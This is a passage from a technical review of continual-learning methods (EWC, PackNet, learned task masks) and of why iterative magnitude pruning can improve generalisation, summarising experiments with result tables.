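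Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply, and on the Lithuanian benchmarks it was often lower than the original model's, despite the training in Lithuanian. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. The Lithuanian text contained hardly any mathematics, and the model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems unless λ was above about a million. At 10¹², training hardly changed the model. Very strong penalties also made its Lithuanian answers less fluent, as measured with a separate Lithuanian language model.

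With the penalty, the model did better in Lithuanian, the new material, as well as keeping more of what it had already learned. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved knowledge that the model could then use in Lithuanian. The study does not establish that the importance estimates were responsible, because it did not compare the method with a uniform penalty, a lower learning rate or replay, any of which might also have kept the model close to its starting point. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than the results on the other six benchmarks, because the study also used MMLU to compute F.

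In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that few fine-tuning methods rely on a weight penalty alone. Only one of the 18 representative methods in their table uses regularisation, and it combines this with replay. They offer three explanations for this.

The first is the memory and computing time required. EWC keeps two extra numbers per weight, the old value and F. At 16 bits each, they take up 8 GB for a model with 2 billion weights and 280 GB for one with 70 billion. Reusing the optimiser's averages, as Li and colleagues propose, saves the time needed to compute F but not this memory, and it requires access to the optimiser's records as well as the model. These requirements are an obstacle mainly at the largest scales, since the Gemma2 experiment took about four hours for each value of λ on eight high-end processors.

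The second explanation is that most fine-tuning now freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which already limits the damage that a penalty would prevent. Chen and colleagues therefore see more promise in applying penalties to the added weights. Their third explanation is that a very large network has so many equally good settings that the important weights may change from task to task. They give no experiment for this, but if correct, it would undermine the premise of EWC more than the other two, because a list of important weights made after one task would soon be out of date.

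## PackNet and the use of pruning to make room for new tasks

PackNet (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network by pruning the network after each task and training the freed weights on the next. It freezes the weights kept for each task, whereas elastic weight consolidation (EWC) still lets important weights change. Pruning lowers each task's accuracy once, but training on later tasks cannot lower it further.

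### The training cycle

PackNet starts with a network that has already learned task 1, and then works as follows:

1. Sort the weights in each layer by absolute value and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
2. Retrain the remaining weights on task 1, which recovers most of the lost accuracy.
3. Freeze these weights permanently and record their positions in a mask.
4. Train the zeroed weights on task 2. The frozen weights stay switched on, so task 2 can use what they compute.
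5. Prune only the weights that task 2 has just trained, retrain and freeze the survivors, and go on to task 3.

Each task also gets its own output layer. To use the network for task 1, a program applies task 1's mask, which sets every weight trained later to zero and restores the network exactly as it was after step 2.

PackNet needs a mask for each task as well as frozen weights. For example, a neuron might have four inputs, all equal to 1, and weights of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.05. Pruning the two weights smallest in magnitude leaves an output of 0.2, if retraining does not change the other two. Training on task 2 then sets the free weights to 0.6 and 0.3, which raises the output to 1.1. Without a mask to exclude these new weights, the output for task 1 would also be 1.1, even though the weights kept for task 1 had not changed.

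Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found the same thing in a mathematical analysis of simple linear networks. When the network had far more inputs than the data required, freezing a share of the weights without masking did not reduce forgetting, probably because the remaining weights could still change enough to disrupt the old task just as much.

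The masks take little storage. A weight frozen for task 2 is used for tasks 2, 3 and 4 but not for task 1, so one task number per weight is enough to define every mask. With four tasks, the number takes 2 bits, a sixteenth of the weight's own 32 bits.

### Dividing up the weights

Mallya and Lazebnik ran most of their experiments on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights below its output layer. The table follows one of their schedules, which prunes 50% of the weights after the first task and 75% of the newly trained weights after each later one.

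| Task | Free weights at the start | Pruned after training | Weights kept | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 million | 50% | 67 million | 50% |
| 2 | 67 million | 75% | 16.75 million | 12.5% |
| 3 | 50.25 million | 75% | 12.6 million | 9.4% |
| 4 | 37.7 million | 75% | 9.4 million | 7.0% |

The first three tasks leave 28.1% of the network for the fourth. Pruning 75% of that share after training on the fourth task would leave 21.1% for a fifth. At that pruning rate, each added task uses a quarter of the free weights, so the free share halves about every 2.4 tasks and is under 3% after ten added tasks.

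Also pruning 75% of the weights after the first task leaves more room for later tasks. Tasks 1 to 3 then take up 25%, 18.8% and 14.1% of the weights, and 42.2% rem、ains for the fourth.

### Birds, cars and flowers

The main experiment began with a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Mallya and Lazebnik then added three datasets whose categories are harder to tell apart: 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 102 kinds of flower. Each dataset had between 2,000 and 8,200 training images. They added the datasets in all six possible orders and ran each order three times.

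Mallya and Lazebnik compared PackNet with separate networks for each task and with a frozen network that gains only new output layers. They also tested Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled wrongly.

| | Separate networks | Frozen network | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet, first pruning 50% | PackNet, first pruning 75% |
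|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 28.42 | 39.23 | 29.33 | 30.87 |
| Birds | 22.57 | 36.76 | 30.42 | 25.72 | 24.95 |
| Cars | 13.97 | 56.42 | 22.97 | 18.08 | 15.75 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 20.50 | 15.21 | 10.09 | 9.75 |
| Storage | 2,173 MB | 562 MB | 562 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB |

Pruning raised the ImageNet error by 0.9 or 2.5 points, depending on how heavily the network was first pruned, and the error then stayed the same while the network learned the other three tasks. With Learning without Forgetting, the ImageNet error rose with each new task, by 10.8 points in total. Compared with the lighter first pruning, the heavier one raised the ImageNet error by 1.5 points but lowered the error on cars by 2.3, so an engineer has to decide in advance how much accuracy on the first task to give up for the later ones.

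The comparison is limited because Mallya and Lazebnik tested their own version of Learning without Forgetting at its default settings and did not test EWC.

Later tasks did worse because they had fewer weights to train. The error on cars was 16.0% when cars were the first task added after ImageNet, 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore advise adding the hardest or least related task first.

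A task may need far fewer weights than these pruning schedules leave it. In one test, PackNet removed 90% of the weights trained for the first added task, which left the task 5% of the network. After retraining, the error on birds was 24.7%, compared with 24.1% without pruning, and the error on cars rose from 15.8% to 17.8%.

PackNet also worked on networks with less redundancy. Pruning half the weights raised the ImageNet error by 0.45 percentage points in ResNet-50, which has 27 million weights, and by 0.04 points in DenseNet-121, which has 8.6 million.

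For all three tasks added to PackNet, but not for ImageNet, pruning 50% of the task's weights and retraining gave a lower error on unseen images than leaving the network unpruned. The ten extra passes through the data during retraining may explain part of the gain. With ResNet-50, PackNet's error on flowers was 7.1%, compared with 8.5% for a separate network. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest that the separate network overfitted the 2,040 flower images, while PackNet had fewer weights to overfit with. This is plausible, but the separate networks did better on birds and cars.

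### The price of frozen weights

PackNet works only in the task-incremental scenario, because the task's identity is needed to select the right mask. A single pass cannot produce answers for all the tasks, since every neuron's output depends on the mask. Four tasks therefore need four passes through the network, and the method provides no way to choose among the four answers.

Frozen weights cannot improve either. If the network learns something useful about animals in general from the bird images, the ImageNet mask switches off the weights that encode it, so positive backward transfer is impossible.

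PackNet uses a compression technique, but the network does not get smaller because new tasks reuse the weights that pruning frees. The fourth task in the table uses 79% of the weights, including its own and those of the earlier tasks. The masks make the stored network 33 MB larger than the dense one. PackNet saves storage only in comparison with four separate networks.

Pruning whole filters instead of single weights would let the network handle every task in one forward pass. Mallya and Lazebnik tried this but could remove only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy fell sharply. Of the 4,000 filters they removed, 3,730 came from the fully connected layers near the output, which left little room for learning new visual features. The error on bird classification was 35.7%, hardly better than with a frozen network, while weight pruning reduced it to 24.2%.

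### Pruning by activation

Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, returned to pruning whole neurons but chose them by their activity. During training, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushes many of them towards zero. The method then measures each neuron's average output over the task's data and treats neurons below a threshold as inactive. It therefore frees neurons that have large weights but rarely respond, which magnitude pruning would keep.

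The method then divides the weights into three groups:

- Weights from active neurons to active neurons hold the old task and stay frozen.
- Weights into inactive neurons, from anywhere, are free for the next task.
- Weights from inactive neurons to active ones stay at zero.

The zeros in the third group protect the old task by preventing old neurons from receiving input from new ones. New neurons can still take input from old ones, but training on the new task does not change the old neurons' outputs. The hidden layers therefore need no masks. Each task has its own output layer or uses a shared one restricted to that task's neurons in the last hidden layer. A single pass can compute the outputs for every task, but the user still has to know which one to use.

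This protection uses up weights. In a layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000, with half the neurons on each side active, the old task keeps 250,000 weights and the next task can train 500,000. The other 250,000, which PackNet could have trained, have to stay at zero for as long as the old task is in use.

Golkar and colleagues set a margin for lost accuracy, usually between 0.05% and 2%, and prune to the sparsest network that stays within it. They call this loss "graceful forgetting", although it comes from pruning.

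Average accuracy on ten permuted-digit tasks was 98.42%, compared with 98.48% for networks trained on one task each. Earlier publications reported 97.0% for EWC and 97.2% for Synaptic Intelligence. The ten tasks used 18% of the neurons in the first hidden layer and 40% in the second, and about 25 tasks fitted before the second layer was full.

A harder test used a sequence of six tasks, each with ten categories of small photographs. With a margin of 1%, a narrow network ran out of free neurons after the fourth task, and accuracy dropped sharply on the last two. With a margin of 2%, it kept enough free neurons to do well on all six. Accepting a slightly larger initial loss on each task gave a better result over the whole sequence.

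In a wider network, the first layer added new filters only for the first two tasks, while the fourth layer kept adding them until the last task. Later tasks could reuse the first layer's filters because early layers detect general features such as edges. Golkar and colleagues conclude that networks for continual learning should be wider near the output.

### Masks that the network learns

PackNet's masks follow from the sizes of the weights, and every later task has to run with all the frozen weights switched on, useful or not. Later methods train the masks themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, describe and test four of them:

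- Piggyback leaves the weights of a pretrained network unchanged and learns which of them to switch on for each task.
- Hard Attention to the Task (HAT) learns nearly binary masks over neurons, together with the weights, and protects the neurons that earlier tasks used.
- Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup) starts from random weights and never trains them. Each task only selects a subset.
- Winning SubNetworks (WSN) trains weights and masks together, and lets each task choose which frozen weights to reuse.

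SupSup also partly handles cases where the task is unknown. It searches for the mask that gives the most confident prediction, assuming that the wrong masks will give less confident ones.

WSN gives every weight a second trainable number, a score, and switches on the weights with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues use the same scheme in their own method, ETCL, with the update

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient × (1 − earlier mask)

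The earlier mask is 1 for any weight that a previous task uses and 0 for all others. The update leaves weights marked 1 unchanged, but it can change the score of every weight. The new task can therefore switch a frozen weight on or off for itself, but cannot alter its value.

Recent methods differ in how much they reuse from earlier tasks. *TSN-Affinity* (2026), which trains agents from recorded behaviour, has a setting that either limits a new task to unused weights or also lets it use frozen ones. *Pruned Adaptation Modules* (2026) adds a small module for each task to a pretrained model and prunes 96% of the module's weights. Reusing modules from related tasks made it harder for the model to adapt to a new task, because those modules had already specialised.

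### Isolated weights against penalties

Wang and colleagues compared the four mask methods with EWC on five sequences of image tasks, with the task known at test time. They treated the tasks within each sequence as dissimilar. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, in per cent.

| | Permuted digits, 10 tasks | 100 photo categories, 10 tasks | The same categories, 20 tasks | MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five different datasets | Mean |
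|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 90.0 | 68.8 | 41.5 | 52.0 | 86.6 | 67.8 |
| HAT | 90.4 | 72.1 | 55.9 | 59.8 | 91.3 | 73.9 |
| Piggyback | 95.7 | 69.8 | 48.5 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 76.2 |
| SupSup | 96.0 | 74.6 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 92.3 | 79.0 |
| WSN | 96.4 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 93.4 | 79.8 |
| Separate networks | 96.7 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 69.5 | 93.6 | 80.1 |

Every mask method beat EWC on every sequence, and WSN nearly matched separate networks. EWC's mean accuracy was 12 points below WSN's, but forgetting explains less than half of that gap, since EWC lost only about 5 points to forgetting on average. On the 20-task version of the photo categories, it lost only 3 points to forgetting but finished 20 points behind WSN. Most of the difference must come from learning each task less well, because the penalty restricted changes to weights that the new task needed.

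Other penalty methods can do better than EWC does here. A method that splits its weights among several small networks and protects them with Memory Aware Synapses averaged 76.4%, slightly above Piggyback and well above HAT.

The ranking changed when the tasks were similar. Wang and colleagues tested the methods on handwriting from different people and on photographs of different celebrities, labelled as smiling or not. Separate networks for each task averaged 73.3% accuracy. SupSup, which shares no trained weights between tasks, averaged 69.7%, and WSN averaged 76.1%. Gradient projection, which changes weights only in directions that hardly affect old tasks, reached 78.9%. ETCL keeps the masks but uses the most similar earlier task to help it start each new one, and it allows limited changes to old output layers. It reached 84.3%. Nearly all of its advantage came from learning new tasks better,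 as old tasks improved by only about one point.

Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar (2026), in *SPARS*, collected results on 200 categories of small photographs, split into ten tasks. When the network was told which task each photograph belonged to, the penalty methods online EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses scored 19.2%, 36.3% and 45.1%. Among the methods that use masks to isolate weights, SupSup scored 40.3% and WSN 49.4%, so the best penalty method beat SupSup. The figures come from several earlier papers, so differences in training could account for part of the spread.

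Their own method combines the two approaches by freezing the weights with the highest Fisher information, putting a penalty on their neighbours in the same filter and leaving the rest free. It scored 61.6%, but the experiments do not show that this division was responsible. The penalty's gradient was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the new task's gradient, too weak to matter much. In the class-incremental version, freezing 700,000 weights rather than 100,000 after each later task changed the score by only about 0.1 points. The learning rate for all layers below the output was only 0.00001, which by itself keeps weights near their old values.

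In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PackNet on a simulated robot arm that learned sequences of ten tasks by trial and error. PackNet forgot nothing, but its average success rate was only 49%, and it learned new tasks more slowly than a network that started afresh each time. Their own method, which uses one network to learn each task and a second to combine the results, succeeded 77% of the time and lost about 2 points to forgetting. Unlike PackNet, it needs to keep a small sample of old experience. The test shows the drawback of PackNet's rigidity, but it included no weight penalty, so it doesn't settle whether EWC would have done better.

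Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Don't Forget the Critic*. Their agents had to find a staircase in five versions of a room, with darkness, monsters or traps, and went through the sequence four times. The scores are average returns over all of training.

| | Basic room | Dark | Monsters | Traps | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
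| PackNet | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| EWC | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Replay with a penalty on outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

EWC was clearly ahead in the basic room and close to PackNet elsewhere. PackNet did badly in the basic room during the first cycle because it could use only the weights trained there and nothing learned in the other rooms. In a second game, where a bird flies between pipes, PackNet's scores on earlier tasks fell as the tasks got harder. Freezing weights prevents such losses in a single pass through the tasks, so they presumably come from further training when a task returns. EWC forgot less in that game but performed worse overall.

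Hiratani's analysis helps to explain why isolation does well on unrelated tasks and less well on related ones. In the linear model, each task switches on a random share α of the inputs. If s is the similarity of two tasks' inputs and r the similarity of their outputs, then

transfer to the new task = αs × (2r − αs)

retention of the old task = 1 − α²s² × (α²s² − 2αsr + 1)

Transfer and retention are both scored so that 1 is perfect performance and 0 is the performance of an untrained network. With s and r at 0.8 and every input on, transfer is 0.64 and retention is 0.77. Switching on only a tenth of the inputs raises retention to 0.99 but cuts transfer to 0.12. A penalty based on the full Fisher matrix keeps retention close to 1 without reducing transfer. The diagonal version that EWC uses is less reliable in this model, although it did nearly as well as a fuller version in a non-linear network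 trained on digits. PackNet should lose less transfer than the random masks, because its later tasks keep all the frozen weights switched on.

Experiments on language models raise a further doubt about freezing, though they freeze parts of a shared model and use no task masks. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that freezing protected old facts only to the extent that it reduced the learning of new ones, whichever part of the model was frozen. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that freezing helped much more in the output embeddings, a table of weights used to score each word or word fragment. Freezing 96.6% of this table removed 68.2% of the forgetting when the frozen part was chosen by how often each fragment occurred, and 66.4% when it was chosen at random. In the rest of the model, freezing had a negligible effect on forgetting until it covered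 weights needed for new learning, which fell by 41.6%.

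## Whether iterative magnitude pruning improves generalisation

Iterative magnitude pruning removes a network's smallest weights over several rounds, with more training after each round. Engineers mostly use it to shrink networks, but the smaller network often does slightly better on unseen examples too. Mallya and Lazebnik saw such a gain when they added tasks to PackNet. However, their pruned networks got ten extra passes through the data during retraining, so the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from removing weights.

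### The argument from size

The traditional argument is that removing weights reduces a network's capacity and therefore its overfitting, so pruning should improve accuracy on unseen examples. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, trace this argument to the 1993 work on Optimal Brain Surgeon, which predicted that networks would overfit if they kept their surplus weights. In 2015 Han, Pool, Tran and Dally suggested that pruning had improved accuracy by finding the right capacity for the network. *Pruning as Regularization* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, still treats the removal of small weights as a limit on capacity that can improve generalisation.

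The argument is sound for small models. Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, each with a small error. A fitted line has only two adjustable numbers, so it averages out the errors. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, errors included, and may swing wildly between the points.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reviews experiments in which standard networks memorised training sets with random labels. The networks evidently had enough capacity to overfit badly, yet they generalised well when the labels were correct. As a network grows, its test error often falls, then rises around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that this pattern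 was known three decades ago and also appears in linear models. Beyond the peak in test error, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones, but their solutions can be more compressible, and so simpler despite the extra weights.

The second premise of the size argument therefore fails for networks beyond the peak. Making such a network smaller should increase its test error, but moderate pruning often reduces it, so something other than size must cause at least part of the improvement.

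### Rewinding and lottery tickets

Jin and colleagues studied a version of iterative magnitude pruning called learning-rate rewinding. It has four steps:

1. Train the network to completion.
2. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest in absolute value.
3. Reset the learning rate to the higher value it had early in training.
4. Repeat from step 1, starting from the weights already learned, until the network is sparse enough.

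Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, so the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ, which is 10.7% after 10 rounds and 0.9% after 21. For most of their image classifiers, the first training run lasted 160 epochs, or passes through the data, and each later round repeated the schedule from epoch 10. A network pruned 21 times therefore trains for 160 + 21 × 150 = 3,310 epochs, about 20 times as long as the dense network it is usually compared with.

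Other versions also change the values of the remaining weights between rounds:

| Version | Where the remaining weights restart | Where the learning rate restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Original iterative magnitude pruning | Their initial random values | The beginning |
| Weight rewinding | Their values early in training | The same early point |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Their current trained values | An early point |

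The original version of iterative magnitude pruning comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to the hypothesis, a randomly initialised dense network contains a sparse subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained alone from the same initial values for at most as many steps. Resetting the weights to their initial values worked on small networks. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later researchers found tickets in larger networks by resetting the weights to the values they had after a little training. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes the evidence for the hypothesis as substantial but not universal, and sensitive to the network's architecture. The hypothesis is only that a sparse network can match the dense one, so even strong evidence for it would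 not show that pruning improves generalisation.

### The same training without pruning

To separate the effect of removing weights from that of extra training, Jin and colleagues ran the procedure without step 2. The network stayed dense but trained for as many epochs as the pruned one, with the same repeated rises and falls in the learning rate. They also trained a series of dense networks, each 80% as wide as the one before, for the normal time to test the effect of size without the extra training.

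The table gives the test error, in per cent, for the version of each method that did best on separate validation images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

| Network and data | Dense, normal training | Pruned | Dense, repeated schedule | Narrower dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
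| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |

For VGG-16, the control matched every pruned network that kept more than 1% of its weights. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, pruning and the control both gave an error of 23.4%. Narrower networks did worse than pruned ones in every case except LeNet, where the difference was negligible.

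These results show that on ordinary data, a network can get the improvement without losing weights. Removing weights may still have an effect, and pruning can still be useful, since a VGG-16 network with a few per cent of its weights did as well as the full one. The comparison is fairly coarse, because Jin and colleagues ran each experiment three times and counted two results as matching if the mean difference was less than one standard deviation from zero.

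The gains from weight rewinding are harder to explain by extra training. Each round resets the remaining weights to early values, so the final network comes from a single run of normal length, and earlier rounds affect it only through which weights they left in place. Its error was still lower than the dense network's with VGG-16 (6.2% against 6.6%) and lower than the control's with LeNet (1.5% against 1.8%). Jin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that regularisation from pruning mattered more for LeNet because its training included no explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

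### Better training and additional regularisation

Test error alone cannot show why two networks improve, so Jin and colleagues also compared the loss on individual training examples. They grouped the examples by the distance between the probabilities from an early version of the network and a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for all others. With two labels, a network that assigns the given label a probability of 0.9 is at a distance of 0.14, and one that assigns it 0.2 is at 1.13. Examples with large distances tend to change the weights most and so have the most influence on what the network learns.

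At the sparsity with the lowest validation error, the pruned networks fitted their training data at least as well as the dense ones in every group. The change was 3.5 to 71 times as large in the most influential fifth of the examples as in the rest. Jin and colleagues call this effect better training. Training loss also fell in the dense control, which is consistent with the repeated schedule causing the effect.

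Heavier pruning of the two CIFAR-10 networks, to 83% sparsity for ResNet-20 and 99% for VGG-16, raised the training loss above that of the dense networks, but the test error was still lower. Jin and colleagues call this additional regularisation. The loss rose most on influential examples, some of which had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3. Fitting such examples less closely can help the network classify new images.

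Jin and colleagues tested this idea by training dense networks on two samples of the data that differed only in a small set of images. In the first sample, these were the images on which pruning had increased the loss most, and in the second they were chosen at random. Test error was higher with the first sample, by up to 0.35 percentage points for ResNet-20 and up to 0.54 points for VGG-16. The images most affected by pruning were therefore less useful for training than random ones, although the differences are small.

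### Training with wrong labels

Ordinary datasets contain few wrong labels, so Jin and colleagues added more. They picked a share of the training images at random and gave each one a different, randomly chosen label. The test labels stayed correct. The table shows the test error of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Training labels changed | Dense, normal training | Dense, repeated schedule | Narrower dense network | Pruned |
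|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 31.5 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| 60% | 62.7 | 59.5 | 26.8 | 25.3 |

The paper reports improvements from pruning of 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6% at the three noise levels. These are percentage-point differences. Relative to the dense network's error, the reductions are about 30%, 51% and 55%. The paper's tables differ slightly from its text, mainly at 60% noise, where the tabulated errors for the pruned network range from 25.3% to 27.9%.

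The smaller network now accounts for most of the gain, and extra training for little of it. The training losses show why. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is for each image the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the image's label.

| Training labels changed | Dense: loss on original labels | Dense: loss on changed labels | Pruned: loss on original labels | Pruned: loss on changed labels |
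|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.28 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.99 |
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.17 | 2.55 |

A loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of 94%, and a loss of 3.28 to less than 4%. The dense network had therefore memorised the wrong labels almost as thoroughly as the correct ones. At 15% noise, pruning widened the gap in loss between correctly and incorrectly labelled images from 0.03 to 2.97. At 60% noise, it widened the gap only from 0.13 to 1.38, because the pruned network also fitted the correct labels much less well.

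Jin and colleagues then trained dense networks only on the images whose training labels matched the pruned network's predictions, for the same number of steps as before. At 60% noise, the dense VGG-16's error fell to 17.8%, well below the pruned network's error. This is good evidence that pruning helped by reducing the influence of wrong labels, and that filtering the data can do so more effectively.

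Pruning beat normal dense training in 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level and matched it in the other two, but the size of the benefit varied. On ImageNet with 15% of labels changed, pruning lowered the error only from 26.4% to 26.1%, and the dense control did slightly better, at 25.95%. A narrower network reached 24.75%, although the text of the paper describes pruning as the better of the two. Narrower LeNets also beat pruned ones at the two higher noise levels, by up to 4 points.

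Removing weights at random beat removing the smallest in 9 of the 13 noisy cases, though not with VGG-16. This suggests that keeping the largest weights isn't essential to stop a network from memorising errors.

### Sparse double descent

More pruning does not steadily reduce overfitting. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained image classifiers with 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels changed, and tested them after each round of pruning. As sparsity rose, the networks went through four phases:

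| Phase | Fit to the training labels | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About the same as the dense network | About the same as the dense network |
| Critical | Still close, but about to fall | Falls below the dense network, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Falls, as the network no longer fits many wrong labels | Rises, often far above the dense network |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

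The critical phase lies around the point where the network has barely enough weights to fit its training set, including the wrong labels. It corresponds to the peak in ordinary double descent, but the network reaches it as weights are removed. The sweet phase usually began above 90% sparsity. When more labels were wrong, the critical phase came at lower sparsity and the sweet phase at higher sparsity. An engineer who removes half of a network's weights to reduce overfitting could therefore make it worse.

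The results of Jin and colleagues fit this pattern. With more than 10% of its weights left, their pruned ResNet-20 had a slightly lower loss on wrongly labelled images than the dense network. This better training is a drawback, because it means the network memorised the wrong labels more closely. The loss on those images rose only when fewer weights were left.

He and colleagues found the same sequence when they removed weights at random or by gradient, and when they changed the method of retraining. They did not see it without added label noise, and suggest that the dip may then be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, or may fall between the few sparsities that most studies test. The dip also nearly disappeared when they used each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy, so stopping training early may avoid much of the harm.

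One possible cause of the dip in test accuracy is how far training moved the weights from their initial values, counting removed weights as zero. On handwritten digits, this distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest. On CIFAR-100, accuracy dipped without a matching peak in the distance, so the distance is at best part of the explanation.

### Pruning as injected noise

In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2020) propose that pruning improves generalisation by disturbing the network during training. Removing a filter changes the signals that reach later layers, and the remaining weights must adapt. Dropout has a similar effect when it switches off random units.

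They measured the disturbance by the share of test accuracy that the network lost immediately after pruning:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A fall from 80% to 76%, for instance, is an instability of 5%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed filters from the last four convolutional layers during training. This removed 42% of VGG-11's weights and 46% of ResNet-18's. For each network, they kept the total number of filters removed and the length of training the same, but varied which filters they removed and how many they removed at a time.

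Pruning methods that caused larger immediate drops in accuracy tended to produce better final networks. Over ten runs of each method, the correlation between stability (how little accuracy dropped immediately after pruning) and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG-11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18. Removing the largest filters reduced accuracy more at first than removing the smallest, but led to higher final accuracy. The gains were modest, from 85.2% for the unpruned VGG-11 to around 86% for the better pruned versions. All these networks still fitted every training image, so removing over 40% of the weights had not left them too small to overfit.

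Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the removal had to be permanent by setting the same filters to zero temporarily and then letting them train again. Holding the filters at zero for fifty batches of 128 images gave almost the same final accuracy as removing them permanently. They also tried adding random noise to the filters' weights instead of setting them to zero. Accuracy rose substantially when the noise lasted for 1,105 batches, about three passes through the data. The disturbance has to last long enough for the rest of the network to adapt to it.

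Larger disturbances helped only up to a point. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 59% of ResNet-18's weights instead of 46%, removing the largest filters no longer gave better results than removing the smallest. Removing the weights all at once also tended to give worse results than removing them over several rounds. Instability and accuracy were still related in three ResNets trained with weight decay and altered copies of the training images, two standard ways to limit overfitting. In those networks, the correlations between stability and accuracy were between −0.42 and −0.51.

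Bartoldson and colleagues think the disturbance from pruning pushes training towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights barely raise it. Less stable pruning was correlated with lower curvature, and lower curvature with higher test accuracy, but flatness could be a by-product of whatever causes the improvement.

### Extra training or noise

Jin et al. and Bartoldson et al. agree that on correctly labelled data, the gain in generalisation does not require permanently removing weights. They disagree about its source, which Jin et al. attribute to extra training and Bartoldson et al. to the noise from removing weights. Extra training cannot explain the gains in Bartoldson et al.'s experiments, because the unpruned network trained just as long. Jin et al.'s control removed no weights, so the noise cannot be necessary for the gains in their experiments.

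Both accounts may describe the same process. Raising the learning rate again also moves a trained network away from its current solution before it settles in a new one. In *Cyclic Sparse Training*, Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024) found that consecutive cycles often ended in solutions separated by a rise in training loss, and that later solutions lay in flatter regions. A single cycle of the same total length did worse than the repeated schedule, so the changes in learning rate matter as well as the extra epochs.

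When labels are wrong, the permanent loss of weights does seem to matter, and neither more training nor temporary noise accounts for the large gains. In one experiment, He and colleagues took pruned networks that had trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels changed, restored the missing weights at zero, and trained the full networks for another 160 epochs at a low learning rate. Even networks from the sweet phase then overfitted severely and lost their gain, whereas in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment the gain had survived when weights were removed only temporarily.

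This result also counts against flatness as a general explanation. When trained at a low learning rate, the restored networks moved away from the sparse networks' solutions and reached sharper solutions than the original dense networks. They should have stayed nearby if the sparse networks had reached a wide, flat region of the dense network's loss. He and colleagues do not rule out that disturbance leads to flatter solutions in lightly pruned networks with correct labels, the case Bartoldson and colleagues studied.

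### Later tests on ordinary data

Gadhikar and colleagues repeated Jin and colleagues' central comparison, this time without label noise. Dense networks trained with the repeated schedule usually did better than the pruned ones, and most of the benefit came in the first few cycles. Gadhikar and colleagues then fixed a random mask before training and gave the sparse network the same schedule. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with that of iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding.

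| Sparsity | Iterative pruning | Random mask, same number of cycles | Random mask, best number of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 92.00 | 92.20 | 92.29 |
| 79% | 91.71 | 90.51 | 90.99 |
| 95% | 89.06 | 85.67 | 85.86 |

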